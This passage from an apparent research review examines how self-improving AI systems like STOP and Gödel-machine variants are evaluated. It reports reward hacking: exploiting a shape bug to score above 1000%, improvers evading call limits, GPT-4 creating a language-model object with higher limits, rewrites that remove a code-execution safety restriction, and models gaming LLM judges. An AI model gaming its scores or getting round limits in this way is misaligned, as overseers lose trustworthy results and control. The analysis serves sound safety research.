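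Xia and colleagues report only one run of the unregularized loop, though they repeated the full RRSI run and got almost the same result (43.7 on the other benchmarks). Language models grade all four of these benchmarks, so a harness might gain by writing in a way that such graders rate highly. That is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because RRSI also gained 4.3 points on a separate engineering benchmark graded by simulators and other fixed programs. The procedure that proposes and selects edits stays the same throughout, so the experiment tests selection by training score, not an improver that rewrites itself.

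Other studies disagree about how much of the improvement carries over to new tasks, even within the same benchmark. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) evolved harnesses on some of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, tested them on others, and found that the improvements generalized only to a limited extent. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) reports more encouraging results, with agents becoming more reliable on tasks excluded from feedback in 10 of 16 evolution runs. Reliability improved in seven of the eight runs where the changes centered on implementation, but in only three of the eight where they centered on reflection.

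Some of the gain that carries over comes from extra computation, as with the three batches of prompts in STOP. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) divides each gain into a part due to overfitting, a part that the original harness could match with more computation per task, and a remainder that may be a real improvement. In 21 cases with statistically significant training gains, the first two parts accounted for much of the total. The unregularized harness in the RRSI experiment used more than twice as many tokens as the original, so its small gain on other tasks may also come partly from extra computation.

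Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the best case for transfer in *Mendel Gödel Machine*. Their system keeps a family tree of coding agents, each of which can edit its own source code. In earlier systems of this type, an agent sees the record of one failed attempt and proposes a fix. In the Mendel Gödel Machine, an agent can also compare its attempts at several tasks, or its own failure with another agent's attempt at the same task. A defect that appears in several attempts is more likely to be general.

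The researchers evolved an agent on 60 tasks from Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in six languages, with Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the fixed model. Its score rose from 50.8% to 93.2%. The finished agent then solved 210 of the 225 tasks in the full benchmark. Even if those 210 included all 60 training tasks, the agent solved 150 of the other 165, or 91%, so there is little sign that it overfit to the training tasks.

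The gains were smaller on different benchmarks. The researchers froze the agent and gave it 60 tasks from each of two collections of real software repairs, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual. Its score rose from 16.7% to 26.7% on SWE-bench Pro and from 41.7% to 55.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual. Percentage points are hard to compare across benchmarks of different difficulty, but the number of failures also fell by less, dropping 12% on SWE-bench Pro and 23% on SWE-bench Multilingual, compared with 86% on the training tasks.

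Each gain was measured on 60 tasks, so the two amount to six and eight extra tasks solved. If one treats the before and after results as separate samples, the combined gain of 14 tasks in 120 is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Comparing the agents task by task could make the result clearer. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that cost limited them to a few independent evolution runs.

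The Huxley-Gödel Machine, an earlier system, started from the same agent and had the same number of evaluations and edits. It reached 77.9% on the training tasks, a gain of 27.1 points, but solved two fewer tasks than the starting agent on SWE-bench Pro and one more on SWE-bench Multilingual. In this comparison, the agent with the higher training score also transferred better, the opposite of what happened among the four RRSI versions.

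## How a flawed task score is exploited through the improver

Testing an improver on new tasks doesn't reveal a mistake in the scoring code if the same code scores those tasks. Lemma 1 doesn't cover such mistakes either, because it compares two averages of the same utilities, and a flaw inflates both. A program can score high because of such a mistake without doing the intended task any better, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

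In ordinary optimization, a flawed score often produces only one bad program, and whoever wanted that program will probably notice that it doesn't work. STOP also uses the program's score to judge the improver that found it. If an improver returns programs that exploit a flaw in the score, its meta-utility goes up and the loop keeps it. It then writes the next improver, which may well inherit whatever led its predecessor to the flaw. The bad programs are easy to overlook because the meta-utility function returns only their average score.

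An improver can exploit the flaw even if nothing in its code is aimed at it. Suppose that 2% of GPT-4's replies exploit the flaw, and that these outscore all the others. An improver that asks for five replies will return an exploit in about 10% of its runs, and one that asks for 50 will do so in about 64%. Asking for more replies would find better programs if the utility were sound, but here it mostly makes the improver return exploits more often.

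Rerunning the evaluation can expose a lucky score, but an exploit will score well again because the flaw is present in every run. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes that when agents rewrite their own harnesses, later versions inherit the changed components, so failures can accumulate from round to round.

### An accuracy above 1000%

Zelikman and colleagues found a flaw of this kind in their own parity task. Their first version of the utility calculated accuracy with this line of Python:

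`acc = np.sum(y_hat == y) / n_test`

Here `y` holds the true labels, `y_hat` the predictions and `n_test` the number of strings to label. The line works if both sets of labels are plain lists of the same length, but it doesn't check that they are. If the predictions are a column and the true labels are a row, the NumPy library compares every prediction with every true label instead of raising an error.

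Take three strings with the true labels 1, 0 and 1. A program that gets all three right but returns them as a column produces this grid:

| | True label 1 | True label 0 | True label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted 1 | match | no match | match |
| Predicted 0 | no match | match | no match |
| Predicted 1 | match | no match | match |

The code counts five matches and divides by three, for an accuracy of 167%.

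With 20 strings, the code makes 400 comparisons but still divides the number of matches by 20. If every prediction is correct, the 20 comparisons between a prediction and its own label all match. The other 380 compare a prediction with another string's label, and about half of them match by chance. That makes 210 matches on average, or 1050%, which fits the reported accuracy of "over 1000%".

| What the program returns | Average number of matches | Average score |
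|---|---|---|
| Correct labels in a row | 20 of 20 | 100% |
| Coin flips in a row | 10 of 20 | 50% |
| Correct labels in a column | 210 of 400 | 1050% |
| Coin flips in a column | 200 of 400 | 1000% |

Random predictions arranged in a column score ten times as high as correct answers arranged in a row. If exactly ten of the 20 true labels are ones, every column of predictions scores 1000%, because each prediction is compared with all 20 labels and matches ten of them, whether it is a one or a zero.

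One such program is enough to put an improver ahead of any that doesn't exploit the flaw. Suppose that on four of STOP's five copies of the task, an improver returns legitimate programs that average 70%. On the fifth, it returns a program that outputs a column of coin flips and scores 1000%. The improver's meta-utility is (4 × 70% + 1000%) / 5, or 256%. An improver that returns only legitimate programs can score at most 100%.

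GPT-4 may have exploited the flaw by accident, since returning a column instead of a row is an easy mistake in numerical code. But the prompt usually shows how the score is calculated, so a model that reads code well enough could find such a flaw and exploit it deliberately.

The version of the utility in the researchers' appendix applies `reshape(-1)` to both arrays before comparing them, which turns an array of any shape into a plain list. The column of correct labels becomes a list of 20, so the code makes 20 comparisons and the score is 100%. The coin flips again score about 50%. The repair doesn't check the number of predictions, so NumPy would still compare a single returned label with all 20 true ones. This is harmless here because one label repeated 20 times scores about 50%, no better than guessing.

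The flaw was easy to notice because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Capping the score at 100% would have hidden the flaw by making a column of coin flips look like a perfect solution. Many other flaws produce believable scores from the start. Chen and colleagues describe one in the robotics study where the robot never completed its target task in 123 rounds. The code that checked whether the robot had reached its target used a spherical boundary, and the agent learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface.

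### Improvers that overspend

Even a correct utility can produce a misleading meta-utility if some improvers use more resources than others. STOP limits how often an improver may call the language model, how many replies it may request in each call and how often it may run the utility. By default, an improver may run the utility just enough times to score the starting solution and each reply once.

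At one stage, Zelikman and colleagues did not strictly enforce these limits. Most of the generated improvers kept to them at first, but those that didn't performed better, so the improver running the loop selected them.

Suppose each reply from GPT-4 has a 10% chance of containing a good parity program. An improver that keeps to a limit of five replies finds one in 41% of its runs. Another improver has a worse prompt, with only a 7% chance per reply, but it ignores the limit and requests 20 replies. It succeeds in 77% of its runs and wins the comparison, although with five replies it would succeed in only 30%. If the limit isn't enforced, an improver can therefore raise its meta-utility by requesting more replies as well as by using a better prompt.

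The researchers first put the limits in the seed improver's prompt, which is part of the code that the loop rewrites. GPT-4 often left them out of its revisions, for "simplification". The researchers then moved them to the description of the utility, which the improver receives as an input, but they note that the model may be less likely to take account of limits that are separate from the code it is revising.

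The model can ignore a written limit, so STOP enforces limits by passing the language model to the improver as an object that restricts its use. In at least one case, GPT-4 proposed an improver that tried to create a new object with higher limits. A small fraction of its other rewrites removed a safety restriction on running generated code.

### When the audit shares the flaw

An audit is supposed to catch such problems, but it can fail if its grader makes the same mistakes as the development score. Chen and colleagues calculate how large the resulting error is. They write the two scores of a system as

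development score = *u* + *b* + noise

audit score = *u* + *λb* + noise

where *u* is the system's true quality and *b* is the bias of the development judge, such as a liking for long answers. The number *λ* measures how much of that bias the audit shares. It is 0 if the audit's errors are unrelated to the bias, and 1 if the audit uses the same judge in the same way.

Subtract the initial system's audit score from the final system's. If the audit's noise averages out to zero for every system the loop could select, what remains is

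expected audited gain − expected true gain = *λ* × (expected growth in *b*)

Suppose a loop improves a system by 3 points and also increases the judge's bias in its favor by 20 points. An audit with *λ* = 0.5 will report a gain of 13 points on average, 10 of which are false. A constant bias would cancel in the subtraction, but a loop tends to select changes that increase the bias. If every accepted change adds at least *δ* to the bias and *λ* isn't negative, the audit overstates the gain by at least *λδ* times the expected number of accepted changes.

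STOP's accuracy bug is an extreme case. Testing the improver on new puzzles but scoring the results with the same faulty line of code would be an audit with *λ* = 1. A column of correct labels would still score about 950 points too high.

The formula assumes that the audit shares the bias in a fixed proportion and that both scores are on the same scale. Real graders meet these assumptions only roughly. Finding *λ* also requires more than the two scores. It requires a reference whose errors are unrelated to the bias, such as a test that runs the code, a fixed set of labeled answers or a panel of experts whose agreement has been measured.

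Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on grade-school math problems with known answers. The model wrote four answers to each question and judged them itself without seeing the correct answer. Training then made it more likely to write answers like those it had accepted. A hidden check compared its final answers with the correct ones. Unlike STOP, this loop changes the model's weights, but both select by a flawed score.

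After two rounds, the judge's pass rate on 1,319 test problems had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, averaged over three training runs, while true accuracy stayed at about 0.20. The model had learned to write wrong answers that the judge would accept. The newly accepted wrong answers were shorter on average and neatly laid out, with faulty arithmetic. When Zhou rewarded correct final answers instead, the judge's overestimate hardly changed and accuracy rose by about 3 points, so the inflation came from rewarding the judge's approval.

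Zhou also had other models grade the same answers. The published acceptance rates for one training run are enough to estimate roughly what gain an audit with each judge would have measured, and what *λ* that gain implies. True accuracy fell by about 1 point in that run.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Gain it would report | Implied *λ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model's own judgment | 65% → 91% | 20 points | 1 |
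| Qwen3-8B | 59% → 83% | 19 points | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 15 points | 0.75 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 12 points | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 5 points | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama, all three accepting | 44% → 55% | 7 points | 0.35 |

Choosing a judge from another company reduced the shared bias without removing it. Requiring three judges to agree did no better than using Llama alone. When Zhou used the agreement of all three as the training reward, the model learned to satisfy them, and the share of its wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%.

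These results come from a setting that left a lot of room for exploitation. Zhou had the model answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low. A judge that accepts everything overstates accuracy by the share of wrong answers, so the gap between the judge's pass rate and the model's accuracy can't be larger than that share. When the model could reason before answering, it got most problems right and the gap was only about 0.09 to 0.13. When the experiment was repeated with a Gemma model, the judge's pass rate rose substantially in three of five runs.

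Another of Zhou's experiments is closer to what STOP's seed improver does. A small model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, then judged them without running them. With one program per problem, the judge's pass rate exceeded the true pass rate by 0.20. When the judge picked the best of 16, the gap was 0.59, while the share of selected programs that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. Searching through more candidates, without any training, was enough to find programs that the judge wrongly passed.

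Making the judge solve the problem first helped. In the math experiment, the judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers when asked to recompute the answer, but only about 1% when it had to write down its own answer before using the one it was judging. This requires a judge that can solve the problem. On the coding problems, it reduced the larger judges' overestimates but made the smallest judge worse, because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong.

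Shared graders are a practical concern for self-improving systems. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies of recursive self-improvement, 34 of which guide development at least partly by a model judge or the system's own judgment. In 14, the system also changes its own evaluator, rubric or tests, and eight of those report no fixed outside reference for the changes. The Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves programs that write proofs and scores them with a panel that includes a grader it evolved itself. The full panel scored its prover above a human-engineered one, but with the evolved grader removed, the prover scored slightly lower, at 4.03 against 4.08.

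### Fixed budgets and private results

AIDE², a system that rewrites the code of an AI research agent, has defenses against both overspending and exploitation of the task scores. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe how it grades each version of the agent:

1. Each version gets the same dollar budget for a task. The budget covers both the language model and the cost of running candidate solutions, so a version can't gain by moving its spending from one to the other.
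2. While it searches, the agent sees only a public score for each solution.
3. It chooses one solution to return, and the system scores that solution on private data that the agent never sees.
4. The average of these private scores decides whether the loop keeps the new version.

In STOP, the utility function that an improver calls during its search also determines its meta-utility. A program that exploits a flaw in that function during the search therefore inflates the final score too. With a separate private score, a solution would gain nothing by merely fitting the public examples.

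Private data doesn't help if the private score contains the same mistake. The outer loop also tries many versions of the agent and keeps the best by private score, so it can still favor versions that suit the private data or exploit a flaw in how it is scored.

Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested for reward hacking on tasks that the loop had not used, following a design from *SpecBench* (2026), a study of reward hacking in coding agents. The agents had to write faster GPU kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on a graphics processor. Each agent saw how much faster its kernel ran in isolation. The researchers then put the kernel into a program that trains a neural network and measured how much of the speedup remained. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2% faster in isolation but either crashed or lost over half of that speedup in training.

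The test covered 38 combinations of a kernel and a training program, with three runs of each. The case counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Agent | Reward-hacking rate | Cases out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% | 21 |
| Version from step 47 | 39% | 15 |
| Final version, from step 85 | 32% | 12 |
| Human-engineered agent | 39% | 15 |

The loop had not selected for this directly. The fall from 21 cases to 12 is about two standard errors if the cases are independent, but they aren't fully independent because many share a training program. The final version's lead of three cases over the human-engineered agent could easily be chance. All the discovered versions also come from a single run of the loop. The definition is also broad, since a kernel that crashes in training may just be fragile and not exploit the speed test at all.

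Srikanth and colleagues caution that the rates don't show which rewrites caused the fall. Some features of the final version might have contributed. For example, every prompt for writing code now includes a reminder that a private test will score the solution and that robust approaches are preferable. Another new feature, which penalizes solutions whose scores stand out from the other top candidates to avoid picking a lucky one, can't have contributed. When the researchers replayed it on the test runs, it never changed which solution the agent chose.

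The final version also fixes a fault in a scoring script. On one task, a single failed test case made the script crash on all the other test cases. The fix was useful, but it can raise an agent's grade without making the agent better at research, so grades on that task from before and after the fix are not strictly comparable.

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) suggests checking for such cases by scoring the same candidates under the flawed and repaired versions of the evaluator. Any difference in scores then comes from the evaluator. If the repaired score would have led to a different choice, repairing the evaluator isn't enough, because the current improver still descends from the wrong candidate. The loop has to go back to the last improver it would have kept under the correct score and continue from there.

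## Why doing tasks well and improving improvers well can come apart

Even a meta-utility free of noise, overfitting and faulty scoring code would only measure how well an improver works on tasks. STOP uses it to choose the program that writes the next improver, and improving an improver is a different job. Zelikman and colleagues justify this choice with two intuitions. The first, described earlier, is that good task improvers tend to be good self-improvers. The second is that choosing improvers by their single-round gains may lead to larger gains over many rounds. They offer both as plausible guesses and concede that a better task improver "need not be better at optimizing itself".

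### Coding well and editing a coder well

Later systems rely on the first intuition too. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) keeps an archive of coding agents that edit their own source code. It scores each agent on programming benchmarks and favors high scorers when choosing which to modify next. The paper argues that self-improvement "is fundamentally a coding task", so an agent that gets better at the benchmark should also get better at editing itself.

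Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, accept this argument for coding but point out that it depends on the benchmark tasks being similar to the job of self-editing. If the benchmark were poetry writing, an agent could learn to write better poems without getting any better at changing its own code. In their system, which they also ran on tasks such as reviewing papers, the part that edits the agent can itself be edited, so it can improve even when the tasks have nothing to do with code. However, the system still chooses parents largely by task score, so selection favors a better way of editing only when it produces descendants that do the tasks better.

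*Beneath the Surface* gives some evidence for the matching argument. On coding tasks, choosing by current score picked out the version with the most potential for further improvement more than 55% of the time. On general tasks it did so less than 25% of the time, which is worse than picking at random.

STOP is a favorable case by this standard, since parity programs and improvers are both short Python programs. But even in coding the match is only partial, because editing an agent also requires working out what to change. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a separate reasoning model reads the log of a failed task and proposes an improvement, and the coding agent implements it. The reasoning model never changes, so better coding can only help with the implementation.

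*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) identifies 145 edits in the system's public logs that a particular failure had prompted. The edited agent solved that task 8.3% of the time, and solved the other tasks its parent had failed 11.6% of the time. The difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that seeing a failure helped the system fix it. The edits may still have been useful, since the reasoning model is instructed to propose general improvements.

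He also tested whether better agents make better edits. On SWE-bench Verified, another collection of software repairs, he measured each parent's quality on half the tasks and the change in score from parent to child on the other half, so that a lucky parent score would not show up as a decline in the child. For each additional ten points of parent quality, the change was 1.5 points smaller, with a confidence interval from 3.5 points smaller to 0.2 points larger. The better coders don't seem to have made better edits.

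This is inconclusive because a better agent has fewer failures left to fix, and those are probably harder to fix. An agent could become a more skillful editor while its edits produce smaller and smaller gains. Only a comparison in which the old and new editors work on the same agent can separate the two effects.

Self-editing did help in one way, according to the logs. When agents edited themselves, 49% of the attempts on SWE-bench produced a working agent, and the rate rose from 43% in the first half of the run to 55% in the second. In another run, the initial agent edited all of its descendants. Only 33% of its attempts worked, and the rate fell from 42% to 23% as the descendants' code grew less like its own. On Polyglot, 75% of attempts worked with self-editing and 23% worked when the initial agent did the editing. Self-editing therefore gave the loop more candidates to choose from, even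 though the average edit was no better. He points out that this advantage is limited, because a success rate that starts at 43% can grow by a factor of at most about 2.3 before it reaches 100%.

### An edit that spares short programs and breaks long ones

The STOP experiments include a clear counterexample to the first intuition. Zelikman and colleagues ran the loop 25 times with GPT-3.5, a weaker model than GPT-4, and only three runs (12%) produced an improvement of at least 3%. Some of the failed improvers did no harm to a task's starting solution but damaged the improver's own code. One of them replaced strings at random, with a low probability for each line.

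Suppose an improver has a 5% chance of damaging each line of a program it rewrites. A five-line program then has a 77% chance of coming through undamaged, and the seed improver, at about twenty lines, has a 36% chance. For a fifty-line improver, about the length of one the researchers print from round ten, the chance is only 8%. If the downstream tasks start from short programs, the defect will hardly affect the meta-utility. It becomes serious in the next round, when the improver has to rewrite itself.

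Tasks with longer starting programs would have exposed this fault, but an improver's code differs from a parity program in other ways too. It contains prompts with blanks for other programs' code, so an improver rewriting it has to keep track of code inside text inside code. An improver's score is also noisier, so one that measures each candidate only once will lose little on parity but may often choose the wrong version of itself.

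Zelikman and colleagues did not see the string-replacing failure with GPT-4, and they don't report how common it was with GPT-3.5. The example shows that doing tasks well and improving improvers well don't always go together, even when both involve writing Python. We can't infer from it how often this happens when the model is good.

### Good results in one round and in many

The second intuition also failed in some of the GPT-3.5 runs. When most rewrites made programs worse, the loop could select an improver that accidentally returned its input unchanged. This was a reasonable choice for one round, because an unchanged program is better than a damaged one. But in the next round the improver returned its own code unchanged too, and progress stopped.

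The starting scores were also misleading. The seed improver had a meta-utility of 65% with GPT-3.5 and 61% with GPT-4. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to GPT-4's more complex programs, such as neural networks that ran out of time. Yet over several rounds, the average score rose with GPT-4 and fell with GPT-3.5, though this compares two models rather than two improvers.

A long run can also make progress when its average edit achieves very little. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, He found that an edit raised the score by 1.1 points on average. A typical edit fixed about seven of 58 tasks and broke about six. He then simulated the loop with edits whose effects averaged zero but varied as much as those of the real edits. The best agent in a simulated run typically reached 51%, compared with 50% in the real run.

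The simulation takes its settings from the same run, so it can't prove that the real edits were worthless on average. But it shows that keeping the best of many varied edits would be enough to explain the rise. If that is what happened, an agent's long-run value depends on how many working descendants it produces and how much they vary, and the average gain from one edit is a poor measure of either.

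### A score that looks several rounds ahead

The natural alternative is to score an improver by the improvers it makes, to score those improvers by the ones they make, and so on. Zelikman and colleagues toss a coin at each step to decide whether to stop, so that the chain ends.

They define the score for *maximizers*, programs that receive a utility and return a solution without being given one to start from. This is mainly a convenience, since a starting solution can be stored in the utility. Let *ũ*(*M*) be the ordinary meta-utility of maximizer *M*. The recursive score *r*(*M*) works like this:

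- With probability λ, *M* works on the downstream tasks and receives the score *ũ*(*M*).
- With probability 1 − λ, *M* first has to find a maximizer with a high recursive score. Call the result *M*₁. The score of *M* is then *r*(*M*₁), which means another coin toss.

The definition mentions *r* on both sides, but so does any recursive program, and it is sound for the same reason. Each toss has a probability λ of ending the process, so the tosses end sooner or later with a score on ordinary tasks. If *M*₂ is the maximizer that *M*₁ finds, and so on, the expected score is

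λ *ũ*(*M*) + λ(1 − λ) *ũ*(*M*₁) + λ(1 − λ)² *ũ*(*M*₂) + …

With λ = 0.5, *M*'s own work on the tasks gets 50% of the weight, its successor's work gets 25%, and the next successor's gets 12.5%. All later generations share the remaining 12.5%. With λ = 1, only the first term is left and the score is the ordinary meta-utility. (The paper defines the score for λ strictly between 0 and 1, so this is the limiting case.)

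Suppose improver A scores 70 on the tasks and always returns itself when asked for a better improver. Improver B scores 60, but its successor scores 80 and every later generation scores 85.

| λ | Weight on the improver's own task score | Recursive score of A | Recursive score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 70 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 70 | 64.2 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 70 | 71.3 |
| 0.25 | 25% | 70 | 77.8 |

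STOP would keep A and make no more progress. A loop with λ at 0.5 or below would keep B if it could measure the scores accurately, but this would be hard because the coin adds its own noise. At λ = 0.5, a single evaluation of B gives 60 half the time. B's average lead over A is only 1.3 points, and the loop would need more than 300 evaluations for that lead to reach two standard errors. Calculating the first few terms of the sum directly would remove this noise.

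Computation is a bigger obstacle. Zelikman and colleagues note that one evaluation involves 1/λ calls to a maximizer on average, so two calls at λ = 0.5 and ten at λ = 0.1. This counts only the chain from *M* to *M*₁ to *M*₂. But a maximizer that is looking for a better maximizer has to score its candidates, and each of those scores starts another chain. If every such search scores *b* candidates, the average number of calls *C* satisfies

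*C* = 1 + (1 − λ)(*b* + 1)*C*, and so *C* = 1 / [1 − (1 − λ)(*b* + 1)]

For *b* = 0 this gives 1/λ again, and for five candidates it gives 2.5 calls at λ = 0.9. But below λ = 5/6, each chain starts more than one new chain on average, and the expected number of calls is infinite. Only a time limit, which Zelikman and colleagues assume for every program, would then end the calculation, so the settings that look furthest ahead could not be run in full.

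Zelikman and colleagues warn that stability does not show that a program is a good maximizer. A program is stable if it returns its own code when asked to find the best possible maximizer. A program that ignores its instructions and prints its own source code is stable. A program that always returns the lowest-scoring candidate is potentially stable too, because when asked for a maximizer it will look for the worst one available, which may well be itself. They remark that nothing in the framework except the seed favors maximizing over minimizing.

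### Judging an agent by its descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, try to estimate an agent's potential for self-improvement with less computation. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, their system grows a family tree of coding agents that edit themselves. It scores each agent using the test results of descendants the search has already produced, without running extra self-improvement trials.

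They call an agent's long-term promise its *metaproductivity*. The broadest version is the expected quality of the final agent that the whole search will return if it expands this agent next. A narrower version looks only at the agent's *clade*, a term from biology for an ancestor together with all its descendants. If the search picks its final agent by true quality, an agent's clade metaproductivity is

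expected value of the highest task score in its clade when the search ends

An agent can therefore have a low score and a high metaproductivity. For example, it might have a better way of inspecting its own code that helps only with later edits. Metaproductivity also depends on the search. The same agent will have a higher metaproductivity if the search has budget left for a hundred more edits than if it has budget for only two.

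Nobody can observe this expected value during the search, so the system estimates it by dividing the total number of tests that members of the clade have passed by the total number they have taken. Suppose agent A passed six of its ten tests, but its two children passed only three of ten each. The estimate for A's clade is 12/30, or 40%. Agent B passed four of ten, and its children passed seven of ten and twelve of twenty, so the estimate for B's clade is 23/40, or about 58%. The Darwin Gödel Machine would tend to expand A, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine would tend to expand B.

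The choice is partly random, so clades with few results can still be chosen. The estimate is an average, although the definition uses the highest score. To reduce this mismatch, the system tests promising agents more often, which gives them more weight in the average. A new agent has no descendants yet, so its estimate is just its own score.

Wang and colleagues tested how well an agent's own score predicts its descendants' scores, using the finished search trees of three systems. For each agent, they found the highest score among its descendants, excluding the agent itself, and correlated it with the number that the system uses to choose parents. The third system in the table, SICA (the Self-Improving Coding Agent), always modifies the agent with the best score so far. The figures in parentheses give more weight to agents with more tests.

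| System | Predictor | Correlation on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks | Correlation on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Agent's own score | 0.44 (0.44) | 0.27 (0.27) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Agent's own score | 0.41 (0.29) | 0.36 (0.38) |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Pooled results of descendants | 0.51 (0.78) | 0.87 (0.63) |

An agent's own score therefore predicts its descendants' performance only weakly. Even a correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. Noise may be part of the reason. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its least promising agents on only ten tasks, and a score near 50% on ten tasks has a standard error of about 16 points. A score that noisy would be a poor predictor even if true task skill and true metaproductivity were perfectly correlated.

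The Huxley-Gödel Machine's higher correlations come with reservations too. Each row describes a different tree with different agents. The pooled results also become available later than an agent's own score, because its descendants must be created and tested first. To keep the predictor from containing its own answer, Wang and colleagues left out the agent itself and the whole branch that contained its best descendant. The correlations therefore show how well the other branches predict that one.

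The system's final agents were slightly better than those of its rivals. Starting from 40% on the 60 SWE-bench tasks, it reached 56.7%, while the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3%, two tasks fewer, and SICA reached 50.0%. The system also used less than half as many processor hours, but some of that reduction comes from running many edits and tests in parallel. University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) describes a later system that chooses parents by the same measure.

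An agent can have high metaproductivity without being good at improving code. Children inherit most of their parent's code, so a strong agent will usually have strong children even if it edits badly. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs, He found that when one parent scored ten points higher than another, its children scored about 6.5 points higher. This makes no difference to someone who only wants one good agent at the end of the search. But an improver's descendants may be excellent because the improver was already a strong agent, not because it edits well.

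### Requiring a proof

The meta-utility, the recursive score and metaproductivity are all measured by trying a program out. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine instead searches for a rewrite together with a proof that making the rewrite now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is.

If the code is left as it is, the search can continue and find a better rewrite later, so a change that brings a quick gain but prevents larger ones will fail the test. The improver that returns everything unchanged, which did well in some of the GPT-3.5 runs, would fail for this reason if better rewrites could be found. Neither of STOP's intuitions is necessary, because the proof has to cover the machine's whole future, including all its later self-improvements.

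Such a proof needs axioms that formally describe the machine's hardware, its initial program, the rewards and costs, and the way its environment responds. For STOP, the environment would include GPT-4. To show that one improver is better than another, the machine would have to prove facts about the programs that GPT-4 will write in reply to prompts it hasn't seen yet. STOP treats GPT-4 as a black box, so it has no axioms describing how GPT-4 responds. Zhang and colleagues call the approach impractical in real-world settings. Schmidhuber notes that the machine must pass over any improvement it can't prove, whether because its axioms are too weak or because the proof would take more time or memory than it has.

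Wang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, a machine that knew the exact clade metaproductivity of every agent could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The setting assumes that only the final agent matters, tests are repeatable, proofs use no resources and every edit uses the same amount. Their actual system only estimates clade metaproductivity from test results, so the theorem explains why they chose this measure but does not guarantee that the system will make the same decisions as a Gödel machine.

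### Why no test can be perfect

A looser requirement would be that the test always gives a correct answer, by whatever method. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, October 2026) proves that no program can do this for all programs. The test, *V*, receives a current program *p* and a proposed replacement *q*, and must always finish and accept *q* if and only if *q* is better.

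The proof needs only a very simple measure of quality. A program scores 1 if it prints 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. Let *p* be a program that prints 0. Now write a program *q* that runs the test on *p* and *q*, looks at the verdict and does the opposite:

- If *V* accepts *q*, then *q* prints 0. It is no better than *p*, so *V* has accepted a false improvement.
- If *V* rejects *q*, then *q* prints 1. It is better than *p*, so *V* has missed a true improvement.

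The program *q* has to refer to its own code, but Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result, guarantees that such a program exists. The argument works for any measure that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some program scores higher than another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics is old. For a fixed *p*, the result is close to Rice's 1953 theorem that no program can decide any nontrivial question about what other programs compute.

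They also close some apparent loopholes. Even a test that only has to find one real improvement in a list of proposals, if there is one, is impossible, because the list can contain a program that does the opposite of whatever the test concludes. Random choices don't help either, because a test that was right at least two thirds of the time on every pair of programs could be turned into a perfect one by working through all its possible coin tosses. Keeping the test secret makes it harder to write the program that defeats it, but that program still exists.

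The theorem still allows a lot of self-improvement. It concerns a guarantee for every possible program, so it does not limit how often a test will be right about the programs that a language model actually writes. A test can also avoid accepting any false improvements. A test that rejects everything does this, and so does a Gödel machine with sound axioms, which also accepts some real improvements, though Moser and colleagues show that it must still miss infinitely many. The theorem covers only automatic tests, so it does not apply to a person who reviews the changes.

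A perfect test is possible if the score includes a time limit and the list of proposals is finite, because the test can run every proposal up to the limit and compare the results. The contrary program can't defeat this test, because it has to run the whole test before it prints anything, and it runs out of time first. STOP works under limits of this kind. Its meta-utility may be noisy and take a lot of compute to measure, but the theorem doesn't rule out measuring it.

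The guarantee then covers only the time-limited score, and repeated improvements in that score can make a program worse. Moser and colleagues construct an example of this. With ten tasks, the initial program solves all of them but takes too long on each, so its time-limited score is 0. Each update makes the program fast on one task but unable to solve another at all.

| Updates accepted | Tasks solved within the limit | Tasks solved with unlimited time |
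|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

A perfect test of the time-limited score would accept all five updates, even though each one reduces the number of tasks the program can solve. The example involves no attempt to deceive the test. Running the programs with a longer limit would reveal the loss, so Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the short limit for ordinary rounds and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one.

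## Experiments that can isolate a better improver

Researchers can test directly whether a later improver is better than an earlier one, but the scores from an ordinary self-improving run aren't enough to tell. Gains may shrink only because the program has become harder to improve, as with the better agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which had fewer failures left to fix. Gains may also rise when an unchanged improver happens to reach a program that is easier to improve.

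### Why more data from the same loop doesn't help

Chen and colleagues prove that repeating the run can't resolve this ambiguity. They divide a self-improving system into the improver *I* and the state *s*, which is everything else the system has kept, such as its current program and memory. Let *g*(*s*, *I*) be the expected gain, as measured by an audit, when improver *I* works on state *s* with a fixed budget. A later improver *I′* is better than *I* at state *s* if *g*(*s*, *I′*) > *g*(*s*, *I*).

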